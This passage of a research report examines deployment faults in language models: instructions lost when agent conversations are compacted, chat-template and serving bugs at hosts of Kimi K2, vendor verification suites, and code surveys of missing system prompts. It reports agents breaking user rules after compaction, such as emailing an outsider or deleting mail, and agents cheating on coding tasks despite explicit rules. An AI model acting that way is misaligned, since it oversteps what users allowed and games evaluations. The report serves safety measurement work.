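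*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often agents break rules that compaction may have removed. Each of its nine tasks set a rule early on and later asked for something the rule forbade. In one, the rule barred email to anyone outside the company, and the user later asked the agent to write to an outside lawyer. None of the seven models broke a rule while it was fully visible. After a single compaction, they broke rules in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5.

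Chen deliberately set tight word limits for the summaries, which made them more likely to lose the rule. In a separate comparison, 88% of summaries kept the rule with a 300-word limit, but only 23% did with a 15-word limit. The 30% figure is therefore a poor estimate for products that allow longer summaries.

Chen's experiments give stronger causal evidence than Yue's case. GLM-5.1 broke no rules in a long, unshortened conversation, so length alone was not responsible. When Chen gave it a summary without the rule, it broke the rule in 60% of runs, and putting the rule back into the same summary reduced that to 0%. The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule about once in 15 runs with its own summaries and eight times in 15 runs with DeepSeek's.

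Compaction did much less damage to behaviour that models also learn in training. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules that existed only in the conversation, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write in English, but by only 6 points for four safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. A safety test made up of plainly harmful requests would therefore tend to miss the loss of conversation-only rules. A template error has almost the opposite effect, since it can weaken trained refusal while leaving the deployer's written instructions in the input.

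The position of a rule in the input also affects whether models follow it after compaction. Chen gave the same rules to three models in four ways. Compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule came from the user, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool's output. Yue's instruction was a user message, the least protected of the four. The agent later reported that it had written the rule into its memory, but that helps only if the software reloads that memory after each compaction.

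Simple truncation is usually worse than summarising. In Chen's comparison, keeping only the newest messages led to violations in 38% of runs, compared with 26% for summaries and 0% for a method that also always kept the oldest turn. Wang and colleagues found that keeping the last five turns preserved almost none of the rules set at the start. AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents, includes a buffer that holds only recent messages. When Chen used this buffer with DeepSeek-V4, the agent broke the rule in all 20 runs. The software reported no error because the buffer was working as designed.

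### Stronger models and real coding sessions

Better models lose fewer rules, but they still lose some. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied long programming tasks in which an agent had to rebuild an existing program. The agent had three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth left out 1.93. A rule left out of one summary rarely comes back, because each summary is based on the previous one.

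Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The models omitted these rules even though the summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary mainly includes what is needed to continue the task, and an agent can continue without the rules on what it must not do.

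They also examined 44 real coding sessions between people and agents, in which users gave 269 instructions. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a missing feature request from its own files, but an instruction such as "don't touch this folder" may exist only in the conversation.

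The gap between 81% and the 17% that Wang and colleagues found is smaller than it looks. They tested mostly smaller models, put rules into long and often unrelated conversations, and included no feature requests. Their 126 naturally occurring rules from software projects are a closer comparison, but no method kept more than 29% of those. For a recent commercial coding agent, a loss of about a third of the user's prohibitions at one compaction is probably a better estimate than a loss of more than four-fifths. The estimate is rough because it comes from only 44 sessions, and a second judge put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%.

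In Salle and colleagues' runs, the cheating began before the first compaction, so a missing rule cannot explain why it started. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also be less likely to include that rule in a summary.

Keeping rules separate from the summary works much better than instructing the summariser to keep them. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any rules into a list and attach the list after compaction. This method kept more than 90% of the rules, and models followed them on 93% to 96% of test questions, up from about 54%. Chen reinserted the exact rule after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens, and the violation rate was 0%. Agents still completed 99% of similar requests that the rule allowed.

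### Why a template check would miss both faults

Every marker and role label could have been correct in both incidents. Checking the chat template would not have found either problem. Running the same weights with the developer's reference template would have found them only if the test also compared the instructions.

A developer can detect a fault like Grok's by comparing the final text sent to the model with the text the company approved. The extra lines would have appeared in the first request after the update. People watching the output noticed the problem within hours, but largely because Grok posts in public and the content was so extreme. A bot that answers customers privately could run much longer with an old instruction that was only slightly harmful.

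In the OpenClaw case, the first request was probably correct, and the software may have worked as designed. A test can catch a rule lost this way only if it runs until compaction occurs and then gives the agent a chance to break the rule. Ordinary performance scores are a poor substitute, because they can stay steady while rules are lost. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, Salle and colleagues found no meaningful change in task scores whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens, even though both models' summaries were dropping rules. A mail tool that required the user's confirmation before each deletion would have protected Yue's inbox even if the summary had omitted the rule.

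## One open-weight model behaving differently across hosting companies: Kimi K2

Many businesses that use an open-weights model pay a hosting company to run it. The host downloads the weights, runs them on its own machines and handles the formatting. Hosts make integration errors too, as the history of Kimi K2 shows. They should make fewer than a developer working alone, because they have specialist staff and serve many customers from one installation.

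Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released K2's weights in July 2025. The model has a trillion weights (Willison, 2025, *Kimi K2 Thinking*), far too many for most customers to run themselves. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) explains that K2 performed differently from host to host and that customers had no easy way to check.

### Wrong sampling settings

In November 2025 Moonshot AI released K2 Thinking, a version that reasons step by step, and users began to report odd benchmark scores. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces a significant portion of these cases to wrong sampling settings, which control how the serving software picks each token from the model's predictions.

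One of the settings is temperature. If the model gives token *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, the software picks that token with probability

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are, and a lower one favours the likeliest tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 94% and 6%. Another setting, top-p, excludes unlikely tokens. At 0.95, the software chooses only from the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. A wrong value for either setting still produces text, so nothing fails.

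Moonshot made its own service stricter by enforcing a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode and checking that customers send the model's earlier reasoning back correctly. For the later K2.5, according to Fireworks' *The Benchmark Gap*, Moonshot told hosts that requests with other values should get an error. Fireworks, one of those hosts, uses the recommended values as defaults but lets customers change them because developers expect to be able to. The same badly configured request can therefore fail at Moonshot and get a normal-looking answer from Fireworks.

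Correcting the settings did not eliminate the differences between hosts. Moonshot saw a stark difference between its own service's results and another company's on one benchmark. It then tested more hosts and found that such differences were widespread.

### Three bugs between K2 and vLLM

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* is an engineer's account of tracking down one such difference. vLLM is widely used open-source software for running models, and the engineer wanted it to match Moonshot's own service at tool calling. A model calls a tool, such as a web search, by writing the tool's name and inputs in a set format, which the serving software has to recognise and pass on to the application.

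The test consisted of 4,000 requests. The table compares Moonshot's service with vLLM before the first fix and after the last.

| | Moonshot's service | vLLM before | vLLM after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests completed | 4,000 | 3,997 | 3,997 |
| Tool calls attempted | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid tool calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Invalid tool calls | 0 | 30 | 318 |

The report's text gives slightly different final counts, 971 valid calls and 316 invalid ones, but by either set of counts valid calls more than quadrupled. vLLM completed the same number of requests before and after, so a host that watched only for failed requests would have seen no problem.

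The most damaging bug left the assistant label off the end of the prompt. Kimi's formatting function adds the label when a particular setting is on, but it accepted that setting through a catch-all for extra options instead of listing it by name. As a security measure, vLLM passes a function only the options that the function lists by name, so it silently dropped the setting. The prompt then ended right after the user's message, and K2 continued the conversation in plain text instead of starting a structured reply. No error appeared because the function can legitimately produce a prompt without the label.

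The engineer found the cause by formatting the prompts separately and sending vLLM the finished text, which resolved most of the failures. Moonshot then listed the setting by name in K2's tokeniser files. The engineer also proposed changing vLLM to pass standard template options even when a model's function accepts them only through a catch-all argument.

A second bug put stray text into the prompt. When K2 calls a tool without writing any text, the text part of its message is empty. vLLM converted this empty text into a list containing one empty item, to fit its standard internal format. Kimi's template was written for plain text, so it printed the list's brackets and field names into the conversation. Turning a list into text is a valid operation, so again there was no error. Moonshot changed the template to check whether it has received text or a list.

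Fireworks had a similar problem with K2.5. Some client programs send an explicit null when an earlier message has no reasoning attached, and the template wrote that null into the prompt as the word "none". Users wondered why the model was mentioning "none", and its tool calls became less reliable. Fireworks now removes the nulls before it builds the prompt.

The third bug affected how vLLM handled K2's output. Each tool call carries an identifier, which in Kimi's format looks like "functions.search:2". K2 sometimes wrote only "search:2", usually because it copied the style of identifiers from another system earlier in the conversation. vLLM's parser tried to split the identifier at the full stop, hit an internal error because there wasn't one, and discarded the whole call, which was otherwise usable. The fix is to rewrite earlier identifiers in Kimi's format before they reach K2, as Moonshot's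 own service already did.

The engineer did not measure accuracy after each fix, so the contributions of the second and third fixes are unknown. Fixing the two prompt errors also made the malformed identifiers less common, so the effects of the fixes overlap.

Many of the 318 invalid calls that remained were for tools that the current request did not include, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents such calls with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts K2 to the tools in the request as the model generates its output. vLLM had no equivalent.

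Some of K2's good behaviour on Moonshot's service therefore came from software that Moonshot had not released with the weights. Fireworks warns hosts, "Don't trust the Hugging Face chat template blindly," and advises them to compare it with the developer's own service. A corrected template helps only those who download it. Moonshot fixed the template separately for each version of K2, and vLLM tells users to check that their copy of the model is newer than the fix.

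### The two vendor verifiers

The engineer's test was the K2 Vendor Verifier, which Moonshot published to help customers compare hosts on performance as well as cost and speed. According to *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the documentation for the version in the evaluation tool EvalScope, the verifier sends a host the same conversations that Moonshot's own service received and checks whether the host's model calls a tool in the same cases. Moonshot has released 2,000 of these conversations, half of the full set, together with its own service's responses from K2 Thinking.

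The main score combines precision *P*, the share of the host's tool calls that match a call in the reference, with recall *R*, the share of the reference's calls that the host also makes:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

After the fixes, vLLM had a precision of 81.96% and a recall of 85.24%, which give an *F*₁ of 0.836, above the rough pass mark of 0.73 for a host. Before the fixes, vLLM attempted so few calls that its *F*₁ could have been at most about 0.32, so the verifier would have easily detected the fault.

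A deployment can pass on this score and still make invalid tool calls. The repaired vLLM scored comfortably above 0.73, but almost a quarter of its calls were invalid. The verifier reports the share of valid calls separately, and a customer needs both numbers.

Moonshot released a broader successor with six checks, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside Kimi K2.6. The model was out by 20 April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026).

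| Check | What it is meant to catch | Moonshot's reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Settings | Hosts that don't enforce the required sampling settings | Every test must pass before the others run |
| OCRBench | Basic faults in image handling, in about five minutes | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro | Errors in preparing images for the model | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Memory bugs and damage from compressed weights, which show up in very long answers | 98.4 |
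| Tool calling | Wrong decisions to call a tool, and invalid inputs | Responses from Moonshot's service |
| SWE-Bench | Faults that appear only in complete coding tasks | Test not released |

A full run took Moonshot AI about 15 hours on two servers with eight AI chips each. A host can manage that before launching a model, but repeating it after every software update would be expensive. Moonshot also works with the developers of vLLM and two other serving programs to fix faults in the programs themselves, and it gives hosts early access to new models so they can test them before customers use them.

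NVIDIA reports using the verifier to evaluate K2.5, and Fireworks says its K2.5 service matched Moonshot's results across the suite. Hugging Face's download page for the newer model, *Kimi K2.6*, directs deployers to the verifier.

### Hosts of newer Kimi models and other families

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, now compares hosts of several open-weights models. According to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*, it runs the official weights itself, following the developer's instructions, to get reference results. It gives each host the same three tests: tool calling, hard academic questions and recall from long documents. It then converts each of the host's results to a percentage of the reference result and averages the three, so a score of 100% means the host matches the reference.

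The next table gives the scores for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026 and has since replaced with K3.1 Pro. The scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API 服务商基准测试与分析* (2026) and use version 1.1 of the index, launched on 9 November 2026.

| Score for Kimi K3, November 2026 | Hosts |
| --- | --- |
| 101% | Parasail, Together AI |
| 100% | Moonshot, Modal, Nebius |
| 99% | Amazon Bedrock, Makora |
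| 98% | Baseten |
| 97% | DigitalOcean, Fireworks |
| 95% | Databricks |

These gaps are small, and some are probably noise, since no host should outperform the reference. Databricks also accepts much shorter conversations than the others, about 205,000 tokens compared with a million. The long-document test uses only about 100,000 tokens, so this limit may not explain Databricks' lower score, but it could cause truncation or context compaction much sooner.

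Some other models vary more between hosts. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) found that some hosts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on tool calling, compared with 37% for the reference. The GLM-5.2 hosts with the tightest limits on answer length cut the model off before it finished reasoning, and got half the reference score or less on the academic questions. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

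gpt-oss-120b had already shown differences soon after its release a year earlier. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, describes a test in which several hosts had a median score of 93.3% on competition maths and Microsoft's Azure had 80.0%. Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the setting for how hard the model should reason, so every request got medium effort whatever the customer had asked for. Microsoft fixed this, and Azure's score was 93.3% in results published five days after the first report. Groq, another host, rose from 86.7% to 93.3% over the same period.

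Public comparison evidently gets some faults fixed quickly, but it doesn't prevent new ones, because hosts keep changing their software to make it faster and cheaper. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compared the outputs of four Llama models at nine hosts with outputs from the original weights. It found that some hosts' outputs differed more from the originals than a different model's would have. The problem is therefore older than Kimi K2 and not limited to Chinese models or tool calling.

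### Whether refusal also differs between hosts

The Kimi case shows that silent template faults reach professional deployments. Neither the six Kimi checks nor the three tests in the accuracy index measure refusal, so it is unknown how many harmful requests K2 answered because of these faults.

The first vLLM bug might have affected how K2 handled harmful requests, because it removed the assistant label, one of the template tokens that carry a strong harm signal in other models. In a test by Budathoki and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-3B answered far more harmful requests without its role markers, but that test also removed the user label, and the model is several hundred times smaller than K2. Without the assistant label, K2 also tended to continue the conversation instead of answering, which could have reduced the number of usable harmful answers.

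High scores on ability tests are weak evidence that a host has preserved a model's safety behaviour. In Lin and colleagues' stray-space test, Mistral-7B kept 94% of its normal maths score but stopped refusing many of the requests it normally refuses. The lowest score in the Kimi K3 table is 95%, and a host with a comparable fault could score that well, though nothing suggests that any of the hosts listed has one.

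No published audit appears to have compared refusal across ordinary hosts of one open-weights model. The nearest is *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of unofficial resellers that claim to provide well-known models. The researchers sent harmful requests, disguised with four jailbreak methods, to the official services and to three resellers, and had a judge score the answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. With one method, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 on Google's own service and about 0.67 through the resellers. With another, GPT-5-mini scored higher through one reseller than on the official service, at 0.04 compared with 0.02. The differences were smaller for DeepSeek-Chat, the only open-weights model in the safety test.

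These differences may have arisen because the resellers were serving models other than those they advertised, not because of formatting. In a test that identifies models by their style of answering, 11 of 24 endpoints resembled a different model from the one advertised. One reseller's DeepSeek-Chat answered like another DeepSeek version, and another reseller's answered like Google's Gemma-2-9B.

The third reseller did seem to serve DeepSeek-Chat. A statistical test found no difference between its answers and the official ones on either set of harmful requests, but found differences in maths and science. A host's answers can therefore differ on ordinary work with no detectable change in safety. The test is not very sensitive, though, and in a controlled trial it missed about 19% of cases in which the team had deliberately substituted another model.

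Little research on hosts has examined safety behaviour. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) compared companies hosting DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and other open-weights models in late 2025. They found differences in speed, input limits and error reporting, including failures that hosts reported as successes. They note that a host may also add its own safety layer or alter the customer's prompt, but they did not measure either. An added safety layer could make a host look safe in a refusal audit even if the model behind it was receiving a faulty template.

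Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, offer a definition that makes the gap easier to see. Part of what they call service integrity is the condition

$$D\big(S(x), M^*(x)\big) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}$$

where *M*\* is the model the customer is paying for, *S* is what the host actually runs, *D* measures how far apart their outputs are, and *ε* is the difference the customer will tolerate. The condition covers only the requests in the set 𝒳. If 𝒳 contains maths problems and tool calls but no harmful requests, a host can satisfy it and still refuse much less than the original.

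Few researchers study this kind of promise. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies on the security of hosted models and found that only 13.3% dealt with service integrity, availability and cost, or accountability. They also found that none of the seven groups of standards and regulations they compared covers service integrity from the customer's side.

A customer who wants to test refusal also has to know which host is running the model. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models through one account, spreads requests for a model across several hosts by default. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found two hosts listed there for DeepSeek R1 with different maximum answer lengths, 4,096 and 16,000 tokens. If one host had a faulty template, a developer might test refusal on a sound host and later have users' requests go to the faulty one. OpenRouter lets developers restrict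 requests to hosts they name, so they can at least deploy on the same host they tested.

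## How often developers make these mistakes

Nobody knows what share of deployed models receive the wrong format or run without their safety prompt. Moonshot could find errors at companies hosting Kimi K2 because anyone can send them requests. Most applications are harder to test from outside, so researchers have studied their source code and users' bug reports instead.

### A scan of 692 projects

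*LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) scanned 692 open-source projects that call language models, containing 171,194 Python files in total. It looked for nine code smells, which are coding habits that lower quality but aren't necessarily bugs, and found at least one in 509 projects (73.5%).

Their detector, SpecDetect4LLM, analyses code without running it. It converts each file into a syntax tree, in which every function call is a node, and applies one rule for each practice. The rule for a missing system message looks for calls that send a list of messages with role labels. It flags a call if neither the call nor the code in the same file that prepares it contains a system message or an equivalent setting.

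| Practice | Projects affected | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model version not pinned | 55.1% | 86.6% | 85.7% |
| Temperature not set | 43.9% | 78.6% | 68.8% |
| Output format not enforced | 43.6% | 86.7% | 76.5% |
| No limit on length, time or retries | 42.1% | 78.3% | 56.2% |
| No system message | 25.3% | 100% | 94.1% |
| Images sent without resizing or cropping | 18.9% | 100% | 60.0% |
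| Several overlapping sampling settings | 13.4% | 100% | 75.0% |
| Reasoning effort not set | 0.9% | – | – |
| No user identifier | 0.7% | – | – |

The precision and recall figures come from a random sample of 381 files, which seven people labelled without seeing the detector's results. The abstract reports 91.3% precision and 71.8% recall overall, but the raw counts give 85.5% and 76.9%.

The system-message rule did best. All 16 of its flags were correct (100% precision), and it missed one of the 17 real cases (94.1% recall). With so few flags, though, its true precision could be as low as about 80%.

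The team searched GitHub for fairly active repositories, with at least three stars and a change in the past year, then added 100 from an earlier survey. The paper reports that the search found 500, but it would have had to find 600 for the total to be 692 after the team removed eight duplicates.

Most of the detector's 28,617 flags have little to do with refusal, and more than half were for model versions. A name such as "gpt-4o" refers to whichever version the provider currently serves, while "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" always refers to the same one. With the shorter name, the weights and the provider's safety filters can change while the developer's code stays the same, so the results of an old refusal test may no longer apply to the model in use. But a developer who pins an open-weights model to an old revision also keeps its old template, including any fault the publisher has since corrected.

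### What a missing system message means

The 25.3% figure is the closest either main survey comes to counting missing safety prompts, but it could be too high or too low.

The estimate could be too high because the detector examines one file at a time. Suppose one file handles the chat page and sends only the user's question, through a client defined in a second file. If the client adds the company's instructions to every request, the model receives a system message, but the detector still flags the call. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues traced all 86 of the detector's mistakes in the sample to limits of this kind. In 60 cases, the detector could not follow a value through variables, wrappers or other files. Another 14 cases depended on settings from elsewhere in the project or set when the program runs, and 12 depended on which path the program takes. They expect that some of the 175 projects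 in which the detector found no system message have one in a layer it cannot examine.

The chat template can also fill the gap, as Qwen-2.5's does with its default system prompt, although that prompt says nothing about harm.

A project counts as affected if a single call lacks a system message, even in a test. The detector flagged 1,665 such calls in 761 files, and the team notes that test suites and copied libraries can distort these counts.

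However, any system message satisfies the rule. The paper's example of corrected code adds one telling the model to act as a computer science tutor and answer clearly. A project with that prompt passes even though it has no safety prompt.

The rule also covers only calls that use role labels. It misses code that sends bare text to a model's completion function, so the survey gives no estimate of how often developers leave out the chat template.

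### An earlier look at 100 applications

In *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (2024), Shao, Huang and colleagues examined 100 open-source applications manually instead of using a detector. They studied the applications as they stood on 22 May 2024, having selected them by hand from more than 500 search results because they solved a real problem and had active users. Each application combined a language model with a vector database, which finds relevant passages in a collection of documents so the software can add them to the prompt.

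They counted a fault as an integration failure only if a developer could reduce it by changing how the parts of the application interact, without fine-tuning the model or patching someone else's library. This report uses "integration error" in a similar sense.

To find such faults, the team collected over 3,000 issue reports that seemed to describe defects. If an issue was closed, they checked the project's history to see whether its developers had confirmed and fixed the bug. If it was still open, they wrote test inputs to reproduce it. This confirmed 320 defects, which they grouped into patterns. Three team members then searched every application for more examples, bringing the total to 546. The work took about eight person-months.

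The team published the results as Hydrangea, a library that gives each defect's type, consequences and location in the code, along with tests that trigger it. It has 18 defect patterns, and 77% of the applications had more than three of them. These five affect what the model receives:

| Defect | Applications | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt exceeds the input limit | 85% | Quivr sent the entire chat history with each request |
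| No check of the input's format | 83% | PDF-ChatBot treated a scanned document as an empty file |
| Unclear context in the prompt | 77% | ChatIQ added invented items to the agenda of a meeting |
| Poor handling of earlier conversation | 44% | PDF-ChatBot could no longer name a document's author a few turns later |
| No restrictions in the prompt | 14% | RealChar broke character when a user asked if it was an AI |

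"Input format" here means the type and encoding of documents, such as a scanned PDF or a text file in an old character set, so the 83% is not a rate of template errors. Few of these applications could have got the chat template wrong, because 82% used OpenAI's GPT models, and OpenAI applies the template itself. Only 10% used Llama. The survey also excluded fine-tuned models, the models most exposed to a mismatch between training and serving templates.

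The 85% figure is more relevant, since truncation can remove a safety prompt or a user's instruction. However, it is dated because token limits have grown. Quivr reached a limit of 4,096 tokens after three or four rounds of conversation. At the same pace, a limit of 128,000 tokens would last roughly a hundred rounds. An agent that reads long files or a full inbox can still reach the larger limit, but an ordinary chatbot with the same code would now do so far less often.

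The 14% comes closest to a loss of refusal. In one of the team's examples, GPT-3 answered a question about breaking into someone's social media account because the prompt did not restrict it. Newer models refuse many such questions without being told to, so the same omission may do less harm today. But the 14% could also be an underestimate. Shao and colleagues point out that developers can't test every possible input, and neither can researchers looking for missing restrictions.

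The two surveys are not fully independent, because Chenail-Larcher and colleagues added 100 repositories from the earlier survey to their sample. These repositories make up at most 14% of the later sample, so the later results do not depend on them.

### Faults that users do not report

Users reported 320 of the 546 defects, or 59%. Most of those are faults that annoy users. For example, when Robby-chatbot pasted whole PDF documents into its prompt and exceeded the input limit, 50 volunteers were dissatisfied with an average of 63% of its answers.

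Users are less likely to report lost refusals, because anyone who asks for help with a crime and gets it has no reason to file a bug report, and other users will not notice the fault. The later search through all 100 applications could have found such faults, but its patterns came from issue reports, so it was more likely to find the kinds of fault that people complain about.

*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) studied a more suitable population. It analysed 705 failures reported by people who fine-tune or run DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models themselves and are therefore responsible for the template. The root causes were the same across the three families, which suggests the problems come more from shared software and habits than from any one model. But the paper also relies on user reports, so it probably misses many silent failures.

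Template errors are well known, but nobody has counted them. In *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) list prompts that combine the system instructions and the user's question in one block, and prompts that lose early instructions when a conversation exceeds the input limit. They warn that without separate roles, a user's instructions can override the developer's policy. They built the list from research papers and companies' guidelines, so it doesn't show how common each mistake is.

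### Templates that arrive missing or wrong

A careful developer can still use the wrong format if the model's publisher supplied it. Missing templates were common among the models that Lin and colleagues studied in 2024, but they have become less common since then. The maintainer of a collection of templates for Hugging Face models stopped promising updates because recent models usually include their own.

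Hugging Face's transformers library once made missing templates harder to notice. If a model had no template, the library used a default one, which might not match the model's training. According to a reply in the forum thread *Chat_template is not set & throwing error*, this caused various problems, and publishers now have to add a template explicitly. The library stopped allowing default templates in version 4.44 (*As of transformers v4.44, default chat template is no longer allowed*, 2025). The change left at least one of the company's own models without a template. In the thread *chat template is none*, kashif, a member of staff, asked whether an internal test tokeniser now needed an update.

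Manacá, which has no template, came out in October 2026, long after that change. In recent versions of the library, the standard formatting function should therefore stop with an error, which is safer than the silent wrong format that Menezes and colleagues warn of. The failure becomes silent again if the developer copies a template from another model to clear the error, or uses other software that guesses one.

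The team tested Manacá with other templates only before its safety training and did not measure refusal, so it is unknown how many refusals the model would lose in the wrong format.

Large companies also publish faulty files. Willison reports in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* that Microsoft released its Phi-4 model with a bug in the tokeniser and a smaller one in the chat template. Willison had noticed stray end-of-turn markers in the model's answers but did not know the cause until Daniel and Michael Han, who created the fine-tuning tool Unsloth, found the bugs and published corrected files. Unsloth also found that OpenAI's own formatting library and the chat template that most serving software uses formatted the same conversation differently for gpt-oss.

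Sometimes the publisher's template is correct, but the deployer receives a different one. A user report from May 2026, *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, describes a version of Google's Gemma 4 whose Hugging Face page shows a long, complex template. When the user downloaded the model through Ollama, which runs models on a user's own computer, Hugging Face supplied a much shorter template. The shorter template still marked the system, user and model turns, so its effect on refusal may have been small. The user investigated only because many models were behaving oddly.

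Official instructions can add to the confusion. In *What is the correct chat template when serving gemma4?*, a vLLM user reports that the template recommended in vLLM's guide dropped the model's reasoning during tool calls. The user says removing the template fixed this, but the reply still recommended using it.

Volunteers also publish their own repaired templates. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* replaces the official templates of three Qwen generations, and had reached version 22.3. *GPT-OSS Improved Chat Template* fixes crashes that occur when a message contains an empty field, a fault that is easy to notice. But each replacement could also differ from the format used in training, and developers have to choose between the versions.

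These cases show that template faults affect well-known models, but we can't estimate a rate from them, because people write about faults and not about templates that work. Unsloth's *Troubleshooting & FAQs* calls an incorrect chat template the most common cause of poor results when a model works in Unsloth but not in other software. The company sees many such problems, so its judgement has some value, but it is not a count and covers only people who noticed a problem. Unsloth's later guide, *troubleshooting inference*, also lists wrong end tokens and doubled or missing start tokens as causes.

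### Counting templates on a model hub

There appears to be no published count of missing or faulty chat templates on Hugging Face or similar sites, though researchers have counted other gaps in what publishers provide. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 159,000 models on Hugging Face, of which only 14% disclosed their training data and 32% specified a licence. *Learning From the Best* (2026) describes unclear usage instructions as a common source of problems for users of the site's models. Poor documentation makes template errors more likely, but a model can lack licence information and still have a correct template.

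A census of templates is feasible, because researchers have done one for another part of the tokeniser. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) examined 3,479 popular Hugging Face repositories by downloading the start of each tokeniser file. It looked for a text-splitting rule that matches letters but not the vowel signs of some scripts. Among text-generation models, 63.3% of the 1,345 repositories it could classify had the rule, but only 52.9% of the 412 distinct tokenisers they used had it.

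The counts differ because people copy tokenisers when they fine-tune a model. Counting repositories can make a fault in one popular base model look like hundreds of separate mistakes. Counting each distinct tokeniser once avoids this, but gives an obscure file the same weight as one that half the site uses. Counting downloads better reflects actual use, but a few large deployments can dominate the figure in any month. A template census would need all three counts for the same reasons.

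Anyone counting these mistakes would also have to decide which template belongs to a model. Some repositories hold many compressed copies of one model in a format called GGUF, and each copy can contain its own template. *Chat Template Editor*, a tool for correcting templates, warns that Hugging Face's interface returns the template from only one of these files, chosen arbitrarily, and that the others may differ. Templates also change. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models and their upstream* (2025) lists edits to tokeniser and chat files among the recurring kinds of change in model repositories, so a count would hold only for the day it was made.

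A program can easily check whether a template exists, but to check whether it is correct, researchers need to know the exact training format, down to the spaces, which publishers do not always document. Even a perfect survey of the files that publishers supply would miss developers who ignore a correct template or apply it twice.

### Why the two kinds of figure should not be multiplied

No survey found so far links the frequency of template errors, or of missing safety prompts, to a measured loss of refusal. About 25.3% of projects have a call with no system message, and in one of Lyu and colleagues' tests, serving a fine-tuned Llama 2 without its safety prompt raised the harmful-response rate by 33.75 percentage points. The product of these two figures, about 8.5 points, is not a meaningful estimate of how much the mistake raises the average project's rate.

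The two figures describe different things. The survey counted calls without any system message, while the experiment removed a prompt written to prevent harm. Most of the applications in the earlier survey used a closed service that applies the template itself, so we can learn little about them from experiments on missing template tokens.

Even if the definitions matched, the product could be badly wrong. For each deployment *i*, let *e*ᵢ be 1 if it contains the error and 0 if it does not, and let *L*ᵢ be the number of points by which the error would raise its harmful-response rate. The average harm across *n* deployments is

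$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i L_i = \bar{e}\,\bar{L} + \operatorname{Cov}(e, L)$$

where the bars mark averages. Multiplying a survey figure by an experimental one gives only the first term. The second, the covariance, is positive if the error is more common where it does more damage, and negative if it is more common where it does less.

The covariance can be large. Suppose that half of 100 deployments run the original Llama 2, where leaving out the safety prompt added 2.75 points, and half run the fine-tuned version, where it added 33.75. If 25 deployments leave the prompt out, multiplying the averages gives an average increase of 4.6 points across all 100. The true figure would be 0.7 if all 25 run the original model and 8.4 if they all run the fine-tuned one. Neither survey recorded which models would lose the most refusals, so there is no way to tell where in that range the true figure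 lies.

How often developers make these errors may well be correlated with how much damage the errors do. Developers who fine-tune a model and write their own serving code have more chances to get the format wrong, and fine-tuning can also make the model more sensitive to the mistake. Multiplying the two figures would then give too low an estimate. But hobbyists may be both more careless and less likely to have fine-tuned a model, which would make the estimate too high.

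There is also no single value for the size of the loss that applies to all models. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 open-weights models and found large differences between families in how often they comply with harmful requests. For borderline answers, the rate also depended strongly on the judge. A loss measured in one model with one judge therefore cannot be applied to a survey of hundreds of projects.

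Both surveys also give every project equal weight, so a flagged repository with three stars counts as much as an application with a million users, though the application could receive far more harmful requests. Some of the flagged code may never have been deployed.

To get a real estimate, researchers would have to measure both defects and harmful answers in the same applications. They could send a fixed set of harmful requests to each application as its developers built it, correct the format or prompt, and send the same requests again. Hydrangea would be a good place to start, because it already has tests that trigger each defect. The 14 applications with no restrictions in their prompts are too few for a reliable rate, but testing them would show whether a defect found in the code leads to harmful answers.

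## What studies of cryptography and other programming interfaces found

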